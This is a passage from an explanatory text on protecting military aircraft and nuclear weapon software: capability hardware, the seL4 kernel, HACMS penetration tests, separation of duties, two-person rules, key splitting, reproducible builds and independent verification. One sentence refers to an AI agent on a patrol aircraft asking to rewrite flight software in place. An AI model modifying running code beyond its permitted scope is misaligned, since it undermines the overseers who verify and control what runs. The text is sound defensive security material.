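Type 0 means unsealed. The "address" in k is a type number, not a place in memory. The navigation software keeps k and gives the agent only s. When the agent returns s, the navigation software unseals it to get the original record. If the agent returns something else, unsealing fails. In Open Se Cura's *Sealing opaque types*, a worked example of the same technique, a failed unsealing returns an empty value.

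Sealing and unsealing are separate permissions. If only the loader may seal but everyone may unseal, the seal works much like a signature, because it shows that the loader approved the pointer but still lets anyone use it. Another kind of sealed capability marks an entry point to a piece of code. The processor unseals it when other software jumps to that point, but that software cannot use it to read or alter the code.

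CHERIoT uses sealing to limit even its own operating system. The scheduler, which decides which task runs next, receives the saved state of each interrupted task as a sealed capability, so it cannot read or change that task's data. Designers can also inspect which authorities each component holds before they install the software, for example to check that a component can connect to only one named server.

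These small processors have only three bits for the type, enough for seven types of data. CHERIoT's designers therefore store a longer type number with the object itself, which allows almost four billion types.

### Separation kernels and the seL4 proof

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions that can communicate only through channels the designer has approved. One partition can hold a complete Linux system with all its flaws while another holds the flight-critical software. An error in the kernel could undo the separation, so the kernel must meet Anderson's requirement that analysts be able to examine it completely.

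The best-known attempt to meet it is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C code that designers can configure as a separation kernel. Its developers describe their proofs in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. They first wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification does not predict. This rules out whole classes of error, including the overflow in the radio example, inside the kernel. They went on to prove three security properties for systems with a suitable access policy:

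- **Authority confinement:** no component will ever gain more authority than the policy predicts.
- **Integrity:** no component can modify data that the policy does not allow it to modify.
- **Confidentiality:** no component can learn about another without permission.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no method can determine, for every set of access rules, whether a program could gain a right it was not given. Authority confinement settles that question for one kernel. If the policy gives the maintenance agent's partition no way to write to the flight software, no sequence of calls to the kernel will create one.

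A computer program checked the proofs. On some processors, the proofs also cover the machine instructions, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine to improve the proof tools. The proof of correctness is about 480,000 lines long.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions on which the results depend. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors lie outside the proof, as do about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof begins once the kernel is correctly loaded in memory, so it relies on something like secure boot to get the right kernel there. The confidentiality result does not cover timing, and one partition might therefore learn something about another from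 how long operations take.

Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are a particular danger on an aircraft. A camera card with this ability could overwrite the kernel. Designers have to verify the software that controls such a device or use separate hardware to restrict the memory it can reach.

The proofs also leave the choice of policy to the designer. If the designer gives the camera partition a channel to the motors, seL4 will maintain that channel. A real system contains tens of thousands of permissions and kernel objects, too many to set by hand, so the developers built tools that generate the settings from a simpler design and prove that the settings match the design. The proof for the program that applies those settings at start-up covered only a precise model of it, not its actual code.

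### The attacks on an unmanned helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its flight computer controlled the aircraft, while its mission computer communicated with the ground and managed the camera.

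DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers compromised the helicopter within an hour. According to seL4's developers, the testers could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere they chose.

Boeing's engineers then moved the mission computer's existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, because everything still shared one partition. Security improved when they divided the software between partitions and rewrote the most important parts, such as the code for communication and encryption, in a language that prevents memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own partition because they expected it to have flaws.

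For the next round, the testers had six weeks, all the source code and documents, and administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any program there, as if they had already broken into the camera software. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers could not get out of the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In a test on a small quadcopter with the same design, the testers attacked from that partition during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the flight functions kept working.

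In February 2017, the team attacked the helicopter in flight with a safety pilot on board. They used a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket to release a virus and try to spread it from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. They also used malicious camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

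The published accounts come from people who managed the programme or built the technology, although the testers were a separate team with a strong incentive to find a way in. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the enemy had no physical access, except in staged attacks such as the one using the USB device. It did not cover radio jamming. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, and relied on the mission computer to protect it from attackers.

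A compromised camera could also misdirect the aircraft by sending false data through its approved channel. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the camera can lock on to a point on the ground, calculate that point's position and guide the aircraft into an orbit around it. The mission software checked data from the camera, but a plausible false position might pass. HACMS also added a separate monitor, called a geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft within a set area.

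### CHERI chips and military uses of seL4 in 2025 and 2026

CHERI needs new processors, and few are available. In November 2025, the CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification and said that SCI Semiconductor planned to mass-produce a chip called ICENI in 2026 (CHERIoT, 2025). The first chips had arrived by March 2026, according to *ICENI on a development board* (CHERIoT, 2026), whose author co-founded SCI. ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz and is meant for small embedded devices.

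A mission computer that runs Linux would need a larger processor. Codasip, a processor designer, has one based on CHERI. CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* describes this processor as part of an evaluation kit built on reprogrammable chips. Harold reports in the trade press that Codasip is selling its low-end processor business to concentrate on CHERI. The UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* identifies chip designers and systems manufacturers as the main groups that would have to adopt the technology. An armed force therefore cannot add CHERI to an existing aircraft through a software update.

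seL4 has got further in defence because it runs on ordinary processors. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, worked with Australia's defence science agency on a device that shows information from networks of different classifications on one screen. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) describes how the aerospace company Collins tested software that plans and coordinates missions for groups of drones. The software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission. It normally uses several processor cores, which seL4 did not yet fully support, so two of its applications had to run elsewhere in the simulation. In this arrangement, seL4 controls what the autonomous software can reach but does not check the flight commands the software sends through its permitted channel.

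Conference abstracts published by seL4 (2026) describe other projects. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has studied the kernel since 2016 and planned to present products based on it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory have built satellite software on seL4, and a contractor is adding a way to run older programs beside it. Other contractors are working on Army ground vehicles and a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers can throw. These are the developers' own accounts, and much of the work is unfinished.

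The Air Force has also chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone for a trial of DARPA's tools for mathematically verifying software. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) lists each such project as lasting about 24 months and does not mention seL4. One aim is to shorten testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade.

### What a valid signature lets through

Suppose someone at the supplier, or a thief with the supplier's signing key, signs a version of the flight software that sends the aircraft off course. Secure boot accepts the signature. The kernel marks the new instructions as executable but not writable, and mseal prevents those markings from being changed. A CHERI processor enforces the bounds on the program's pointers, and seL4 gives the program all the authority the policy assigns to the flight partition. These mechanisms then protect the harmful version from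 alteration.

Partitions still limit what some harmful updates can do. A signed but malicious camera program would be confined like the one on the Little Bird. But the flight software needs access to the controls, so a malicious version can use that access too.

Cofer and colleagues accepted a similar limit for commands. They assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because they thought it a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. They saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. A geofence could still keep the aircraft within its area if the person who signed the flight software cannot also sign a change to the geofence.

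## Dividing authority between people

Giving the flight software and the geofence different signers is an example of separation of duties, which bookkeepers practised long before computers. In a typical purchase, one clerk orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays only if the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree. A clerk who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived needs help from the others.

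### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into rules for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and error, which the military's secrecy rules did little to prevent. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a meeting held that October in response to the paper. NSA's National Computer Security Center was one of the meeting's sponsors.

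In the model, users never change protected data directly. They run a procedure that someone has certified, meaning that a person has examined it and concluded that it always leaves the data in a valid state. The main rules are:

- Only a certified procedure may change protected data.
- The computer keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and refuses all others.
- The people who draw up the list must keep conflicting duties apart.
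- Every procedure writes to a log that users can add to but not alter.
- Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

This is stricter than the access matrix for the patrol aircraft, which lets the technician modify the flight software with any program. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the technician could modify it only by running a particular installation procedure and passing any checks it contains.

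Biba's strict policy stops a high-integrity repair tool from reading an unverified fault log. Clark and Wilson's model lets a procedure accept unverified input if the certifier has established that the procedure will either convert the input into valid data or reject it. The computer can enforce the list, but it cannot check whether the certifier assessed the procedure properly.

### A software change with four people

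Suppose the supplier wants to correct the aircraft's navigation fault. The force could divide the work like this:

| Role | Person | Procedure | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Supplier's engineer | Submit | Proposed software |
| Reviewer | Software engineer at the base | Record a review | Review record |
| Approver | Engineering officer | Approve | Approval list |
| Installer | Technician | Install | Flight software |

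The author submits a file, and the computer calculates its hash. The reviewer reads and tests the code, then records the result against that hash. The approver decides whether this aircraft should have the change now, which may depend on matters outside the code, such as a mission the next morning. If it should, the approver adds the hash to the approval list. The installation procedure hashes the file again and stops unless the resulting hash is on the list.

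The hash will not match if the author swaps the file after the review, and a version the technician writes privately will not be on the approval list. To install unapproved code, either of them would have to deceive or recruit someone else.

The division fails if the technician can also certify the installation procedure. The technician could replace it with a version that skips the hash check, and the list would still show an authorised user running a certified procedure. The force could instead have the security officer, who has no right to install anything, certify the procedure. A dishonest officer could still certify a harmful procedure, but would need the technician to run it.

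Dividing authority also protects the log. Under NIST's control on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who administer access do not also administer audit records. Otherwise the security officer could grant a right, use it and erase the entry. The control also states that conflicts can span several systems. For example, the technician might hold only the installer's role at the base but also have an account on the supplier's server with permission to submit code.

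### Fixed conflicts and case-by-case conflicts

A force can enforce these divisions in two ways. Under static separation of duties, nobody who holds the author's role may also hold the reviewer's, and an inspector can check this by reading the list of who holds each role. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles, but the computer blocks them from reviewing any change they wrote.

The difference matters most at a small base. If it has two software engineers, a fixed rule means that one always writes code and the other always reviews it. The case-by-case rule lets each review the other's work, but it also lets them trade favours by approving each other's code unread. Under either rule, changes stop when one of them is away.

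To apply the case-by-case rule, the computer has to record who did what on each change and detect when two accounts belong to the same person. Some systems check only that a user doesn't use both roles in one login session, so an engineer could submit a change, log out, log back in as a reviewer and approve it.

The certifier's role must stay permanently separate from the others, because someone who certifies a weak installation procedure can exploit it on every later change, including changes other people wrote. Authors and reviewers can swap roles more safely, since writing one change gives an engineer no special power over the next.

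### The US Air Force's Two-Person Concept

The US Air Force strictly divides authority over nuclear weapons, the systems that carry them and certain critical components. Its rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction amended in 2022. The parent directive is the department's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (January 2026).

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. The two-person team has to meet demanding conditions. A commander authorises each member, and a supervisor verifies that the member:

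- holds certification under a programme that screens people for reliability;
- knows the nuclear safety and security requirements of the task;
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure;
- has completed the training;
- has been assigned to the task.

A guard who can watch a technician but cannot tell a correct procedure from a wrong one does not qualify. Team members must also stop any incorrect act and report it immediately. Someone who doesn't qualify may enter for a specific task only if a qualified team escorts them.

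People must report a violation whenever someone alone in the zone had a chance to tamper, even if nothing happened. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached anything important. The instruction's example is someone using a lavatory inside the zone that gives no access to the weapon.

Further rules keep the two people from sharing the same weakness. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. The person who controls entry cannot pair with someone inside. The Air Force also bars people from teams that could reach a weapon if they have access to "Sigma 14" information, a US Energy Department category that covers ways of bypassing a weapon's safeguards. This keeps people who know how to defeat the controls from having the chance to do so.

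An emergency can suspend the rule if it immediately threatens people's safety or the security of the weapon or component. Exercises do not count as emergencies, and the unit must report any use of the exception to its weapons safety office. Weapon safety rules can authorise other exceptions. For example, during some maintenance at missile launch centres, a single qualified member may watch a door that has two combination locks. In one permitted arrangement, that member knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also fits a numbered seal and confirms the number with people at another site. The team must not keep spare seals on site, so that nobody there can break the seal and replace it unnoticed.

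The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the concept than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual could not perform an unauthorised act. The 2020 instruction that replaced it aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

### Dual authorization in NIST's controls

For ordinary computers, American agencies can use NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards. Two of its entries require dual authorization, which NIST also calls two-person control.

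Under AC-3(2), the system will not carry out a listed command or other action until two authorised people approve it. On the aircraft's computer, the list might include deleting the log or exporting the target file. A TPM policy that requires two signatures is one way to enforce this rule.

CM-5(4) covers changes to chosen parts of a system and to information about it, including operating procedures. Two qualified people must approve and implement each change, and both are accountable for it. They need enough skill to determine whether the proposed change correctly implements what was approved earlier. A commander with no software training could give one of the approvals under AC-3(2) but would be a poor choice under CM-5(4).

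An agency decides which commands need two approvals under AC-3(2) and which components need two approvals to change under CM-5(4), so it can adopt either control and still leave out something important. If it includes the aircraft's flight software but not the access list, one person can still give a friend the right to approve changes.

When an action needs two people's approval, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duties among different people to reduce the risk of collusion. It also advises them to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

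### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. Ordinary access rules did not stop him because administrators need wide access to keep computers running. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told a House committee on 18 June that about 1,000 administrators had that level of authority in some parts of the network. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors.

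Alexander described the remedy differently as the weeks passed. At that hearing, according to Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013), he was considering having fewer administrators and requiring employees to pair up before opening classified documents. Five days later he announced a "two-man rule" on television. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described it as a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. By 19 July, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) was reporting that two administrators would have to work simultaneously to access key information. An account quoted by Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* adds that server rooms were now locked and required a team of two. Alexander said there were about 15,000 sites to fix.

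Most of what the public knows about the result comes from an audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The audit was secret until June 2017, when the department released a heavily redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017). The NSA had begun 40 measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. Auditors examined seven that they considered especially important and visited four sites.

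The NSA had properly carried out two of those seven, a new system of graded administrator access and a count of its administrators. It had partly carried out two more, the two-person rule and stronger login checks. The other three had not worked. The Department of Defense Inspector General found no guidance on managing keys for the server rooms, and saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites. Two people sent into such a room to repair one machine could open others unrelated to their task.

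The two-person measure in the audit applied only to entering data centres and machine rooms, and did not require a second check on each attempt to reach sensitive information. Controls at the door would not stop an administrator from copying files over the network.

Accounts also differ on whether the NSA reduced its number of privileged users. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) says that the agency culled its administrators. The auditors confirmed that it had removed privileged access from people who did not need it, but found that the total number of privileged users had not fallen. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many it had. After it revoked some users' access and made them reapply, the number rose steadily.

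NSA officials replied that they had acted quickly after a serious breach and that several layers of protection had significantly reduced the risk, even though no single measure could remove it. The auditors agreed that some risks had fallen but criticised the agency for declaring measures complete without a plan for judging whether they worked.

### Splitting a key between holders

A rule that requires two approvals still depends on the computer that counts them. If one machine at the base holds the key to an aircraft's target file, an attacker who controls that machine can take the key without the approvals. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides the key so that no single machine or person has it.

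The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 5. A person called the dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer then calculates a share for each of three holders:

```
f(x) = 5 + 3x  (mod 11)

holder 1:  f(1) =  8        share (1, 8)
holder 2:  f(2) = 11 = 0    share (2, 0)
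holder 3:  f(3) = 14 = 3    share (3, 3)
```

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. Any two holders can work back to it:

```
1 and 2:  slope = 0 - 8 = -8 = 3          key = 8 - 3 = 5
1 and 3:  slope = (3 - 8)/2 = 6/2 = 3     key = 8 - 3 = 5
2 and 3:  slope = 3 - 0 = 3               key = 0 - 6 = 5
```

One share reveals nothing about the key. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through (1, 8), but for every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would take the line through that point, so all eleven keys remain equally likely. A real system uses the same arithmetic with very large numbers. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with an *x²* term, which takes three points to determine.

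The basic method does not protect against a false share. If holder 2 supplies 1 instead of 0, the calculation with holder 1 gives 4, and the holders cannot tell from the result who lied. Practical schemes add checks on each share.

Military staff change posts, and a departing holder may keep a copy of their share. The remaining holders can make that copy useless without changing the key by adding a second line that passes through zero. With the line 4x, the shares become (1, 1), (2, 8) and (3, 4), which still give the key, 5. Combining holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gives 8 instead. This works only if the remaining holders delete their old shares, because any two old shares still reveal the key.

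### Signing without rebuilding the key

When two holders combine their shares, the whole key exists for a moment on the computer that does the calculation. An attacker who controls that computer can copy the key. If the key signs software, the attacker could then approve any number of later updates without anyone else's consent.

Threshold signing avoids this by combining partial signatures instead of shares. Continue with the key 5, and suppose that signing means multiplying the key by the software's hash, which is 4. For holders 1 and 2, the earlier calculation of the key simplifies to twice the first share minus the second, and the same combination works on their partial signatures:

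```
with the whole key:  5 x 4 = 20 = 9

holder 1:  8 x 4 = 32 = 10
holder 2:  0 x 4 = 0
combined:  2 x 10 - 0 = 20 = 9
```

The result is the same, but no machine has calculated 5. In this small example, anyone could find the key by dividing 9 by 4. Real schemes use a form of multiplication that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Each holder sees the hash and can refuse to sign. The aircraft checks the finished signature against one ordinary public key, so threshold signing may need no change to its start-up software. In many schemes the signature does not show which holders took part, so the force has to record that separately. The force also has to avoid having a dealer create the shares, since the dealer would know the whole key. The holders can instead generate their shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

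An attacker who broke into the key service PALÆMON could bypass its board. Threshold signing divides the signing key among several holders, so breaking into one holder's computer would give an attacker only one share of the key.

### How many holders to require

Requiring more approvals makes a corrupt change harder, but it also makes a legitimate one more likely to be delayed. Suppose each holder is independently compromised with probability 1% and absent with probability 10%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any armed force.

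| Rule | Enough holders compromised to approve | Too few holders present |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 10% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Two of three | about 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | about 0.001% | about 0.9% |

Under two of two, an attacker needs both holders, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. The force also needs both to be present, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. For two of three, the calculation adds the chance that exactly two holders are compromised or absent to the chance that all three are:

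```
compromised:  3 x 0.01² x 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298
absent:       3 x 0.1²  x 0.9  + 0.1³  = 0.028
```

Requiring approval from any two of three holders makes both corrupt approvals and delays less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring both of two holders to approve protects slightly better against corruption than two of three, but a change is almost seven times as likely to be delayed. Letting either of two people approve alone causes fewer delays than a single holder but nearly doubles the risk of a corrupt approval. Requiring three of five reduces both risks further than two of three, but the force has to clear, train and equip five people.

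A force could use different rules for different actions. It might require two of three key holders to approve installing a routine correction, but let any one of them remove a stolen key from the approved list, because delay there is more dangerous than a mistake.

All of these results depend on the holders failing independently. People who work in the same unit may share a commander, a type of computer or a fault in their tools, and one of them may recruit another.

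### Collusion

If a corrupt holder can persuade a colleague one time in ten, the probability that both members of a particular pair are corrupt is at least 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, which is ten times the figure for two of two in the table. Schneier compares the NSA's position with the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption material to the Soviet Union. Walker recruited another Navy communications specialist, as well as his brother and son. If two of these people had been on duty together, a two-person rule would not have stopped them.

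Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could safely work together only by chance. If a base has ten qualified reviewers and a dishonest author has one accomplice among them, a random draw picks the accomplice 10% of the time. But an author who learns the reviewer's name and can withdraw a change without explanation may keep resubmitting it until the accomplice is drawn. Seven attempts give the author a just over 50% chance of drawing the accomplice. The computer should therefore choose the reviewer after the author submits the change, and record every withdrawal.

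Rotation also has drawbacks. A reviewer who has worked on the same navigation software for years may notice a mistake that a newcomer would miss. If a base has only two qualified people, there is nobody to rotate in.

### Approval without reading

Honest people can also defeat a two-person rule by approving work they have not checked. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Several people were supposed to check the missiles before the flight to Louisiana. Some skipped the check, and a navigator looked only at the wing with no nuclear missiles. Nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours.

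Careful code review helps, but it does not find every flaw. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. The developers knew they were looking for security flaws, and nobody was trying to hide the flaws. A reviewer of flight software may face an author who has disguised a harmful change.

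In a study of compulsory second checks, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The hospital required two nurses to check most of these doses, but only about 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the calculated dose. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, though they may have made that choice in circumstances that differed in other ways.

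A code reviewer can be influenced in the same way as someone checking a medicine dose. An author who writes "corrects the rounding fault, all tests pass" has told the reviewer what to expect. A force can ask the reviewer to run separate tests and write down what the code does before reading the author's explanation. The US Air Force goes further for nuclear software and has a separate organisation verify the work.

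## The path of a change from request to installed code

Separate verification of nuclear software is one step on a longer path. Before the correction for the patrol aircraft's navigation fault can run on the mission computer, people have to request it, assess its effects and approve it. They then build a program from the approved code, test it, sign it, deliver it to the base and load it, keeping records throughout. An attacker needs to corrupt only one of these steps if no later step would reveal the change.

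The NIST catalogue, a general American rulebook that the Defense Department draws on for its own systems, leaves many decisions to each agency, such as which changes need approval and how long to keep the records. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual known as DAFMAN 91-119, is much stricter. It covers software that helps to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It would not apply to an ordinary patrol aircraft, though it would apply to similar software on a nuclear bomber.

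The Air Force last amended the manual in August 2022 and has since begun to replace it. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, describes a three-day session in which more than 80 specialists, some from industry, worked on the rewrite. One aim was to give weapons programmes more flexibility. Catanach (2025), in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*, dates the session to June 2025 and says the Air Force expected to publish the new version later that year. A July 2026 copy of the manual still showed the 2022 amendment as the latest, so the older rules appear to remain in force.

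### From a request to an approval

Under CM-3, NIST's control for managing system changes, an agency first lists the kinds of change that need approval, which can include settings and operating procedures as well as code. A board then reviews each proposal and accepts or rejects it. One optional addition uses software to track proposals, flag overdue decisions, and block each change until it has the required approvals. Another puts security staff on the board, because a change to one setting can have unexpected effects elsewhere. NIST also offers a rule that bars people directly involved in developing the system from designing this procedure.

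Someone with the right skills has to analyse the change's effects on security before it is installed. For the navigation correction, the analyst would find out which other programs use the aircraft's position. If the geofence is one of them, an error in the correction could move the geofence's boundary.

US defence contracts have traditionally sorted engineering changes into two classes. The government must approve a Class I change, which affects things like performance, safety or cost. The contractor can make a Class II change once the government agrees that it is minor. The aircraft's computer also needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the security risk of running it. A large change can require a new authorization.

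The nuclear manual treats scripts, configuration files and data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does, so a technician who edits a settings file may be changing nuclear software. The manual sorts changes by their effect on "critical signals", the messages that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. A component affects a signal if it can interpret the signal, or if it can alter the signal without the receiver noticing. A converter that passes along an encrypted message it cannot read does not affect the signal.

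The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks a change needs:

| Check | Typical software | Who carries it out | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | Ordinary software that connects to nuclear-critical software | Usually the developer | Disturbance of critical signals |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) | Software that carries targeting data or supplies navigation data | An independent organisation | Failure to meet the safety requirements |
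| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal | An independent organisation | The same failures, sabotage, and any unintended action that could violate nuclear safety |

On a nuclear bomber, the check required for the navigation correction would depend on where the fault was. A correction to the only source of navigation data would normally need NSATE. If the bomber combined an inertial system with radar, a correction to either source might not need it, because the other source works by different physical principles. The program that combines their readings would most likely need NSCCA, so correcting one line there could take more work than making a large correction to the radar software.

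A change can also need checking even when the source code stays the same. If engineers move certified software to a new processor or build it with different tools, the independent organisation has to examine the effects. The safety branch can order regression testing when small changes across several releases might together affect critical signals. Without this power, a saboteur could split a harmful change into parts that each looked too small to matter.

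The branch certifies a release as a whole. It may reject one that contains a known safety fault, even if the programme promises to fix the fault in a later version. A programme that cannot meet a rule must obtain a formal deviation. Under a memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2023), ordinary commercial equipment used with nuclear weapons stays certified only while it remains in its original condition. A modification that could affect the equipment's software needs the branch's approval. The memorandum was to lapse after a year unless the Air Force incorporated it into the companion manual on weapon design.

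### Turning approved source code into a program

The people who approve the navigation correction read its source code, but the aircraft runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. If two untampered builds of the same source can produce different files, nobody can tell by comparing files whether the installed program came from the approved code.

A build is reproducible if independent people who use the same source, tools and settings obtain exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. The tools may insert the current time or the name of the folder, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them. Developers can remove these differences by fixing the date and sorting the files. The base can then repeat the supplier's build and compare hashes:

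```
supplier:  build(source, tools, settings)  ->  7c1f
base:      build(source, tools, settings)  ->  7c1f    accept

or  ->  e90a    investigate
```

This comparison can detect attacks like the one on SolarWinds, an American software company. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks, to government agencies and large businesses. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to the system that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike analysed the tool they had planted there, which it named SUNSPOT. SUNSPOT waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original afterwards, so a later inspection of the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

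SolarWinds signed the altered program with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers used the back door against a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies. Each customer's signature check worked correctly because the program had come from SolarWinds, but the failure was in the build. A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file, but Orion's customers lacked the source code to make one. NIST offers an optional ban on programs that come without source code, with exceptions for compelling mission needs.

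Under the nuclear manual, the independent verifiers finish their work with this kind of comparison. They should recompile the software themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the file that the developer delivered. Several rules for programmers make the comparison meaningful:

- New software is written in Ada, C or C++, and later changes use the original language. Exceptions need approval.
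- Just-in-time compilation, in which a program translates parts of itself into machine instructions as it runs, is not acceptable, because the instructions can differ from one run to the next.
- The program occupies the same places in memory every time it starts.
- No program can modify its own instructions or those of another program.

These rules ensure that the running program is the one the verifiers examined. An AI agent would break the last rule if it rewrote part of the flight software in place, as the agent on the patrol aircraft asked to do.

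The comparison would not reveal harmful instructions secretly inserted by the compiler, because developers and verifiers should use the same compiler and the instructions would appear in both files. The Department of the Air Force therefore requires developers to get compilers through a "blind buy", in which the seller cannot tell that the customer works on nuclear weapons. A seller who wanted to sabotage the weapon would have to tamper with copies for many other customers, any of whom might notice. The verifiers get their own copy from the original provider, so the developer has no chance to alter it. The compiler needs no certification, but the safety branch can exclude a tool or vendor because of intelligence about threats.

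### Testing by people who look for sabotage

NIST requires little independence in testing a change. The people testing the navigation correction, for example, could work for the organisation that wrote it. The standard option is to test and document the change before finishing its installation. A further option is a separate test environment, where staff look for flaws, incompatibility and "intentional malice". The test machine should resemble the real one as closely as practical.

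For nuclear software that needs NSATE or NSCCA, the verifiers must be independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work. The two groups cannot belong to the same company. If both belong to the government, the first manager they share must be the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A former verifier cannot join the developers of the same software for three years or the length of the latest release cycle, whichever is longer. The programme office, which wants the software finished, still chooses the verifiers, but the safety branch must approve them.

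The verifiers keep their methods secret from the developers because a saboteur who knew the tests could write a harmful function that stayed inactive during all of them. The verifiers sign non-disclosure agreements, and their fault reports should not reveal which test found a fault. However, an honest developer who cannot repeat the failed test may need longer to find the fault.

Ordinary testing establishes that software does what it should, but NSCCA must also establish that it does nothing else. Suppose navigation software contains a hidden function that shifts the target by a kilometre after a particular radio message. The software could pass every test of normal navigation, because testers cannot try every possible message. The verifiers must therefore also read the source code, not just the documentation. Automatically generated code has to be clear enough for them to audit. When a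 developer modifies certified software, the verifiers examine the modified lines and every component connected to that software.

One rule bans code that the program never uses. The preferred way to enforce it is to record which statements run during testing. In the navigation example, the statements that shift the target would never run during testing, and the verifiers would want to know why. Some legitimate code, such as the response to a rare hardware fault, also doesn't run in tests. Developers can keep such code if they document the reason, so a saboteur would probably try to disguise the harmful function as error handling.

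Verifiers send ordinary fault reports to the programme office. If a fault looks deliberate, they must report it directly to the safety branch. Nobody in the programme office can then suppress the report to protect a colleague or a schedule.

### Records that connect the steps

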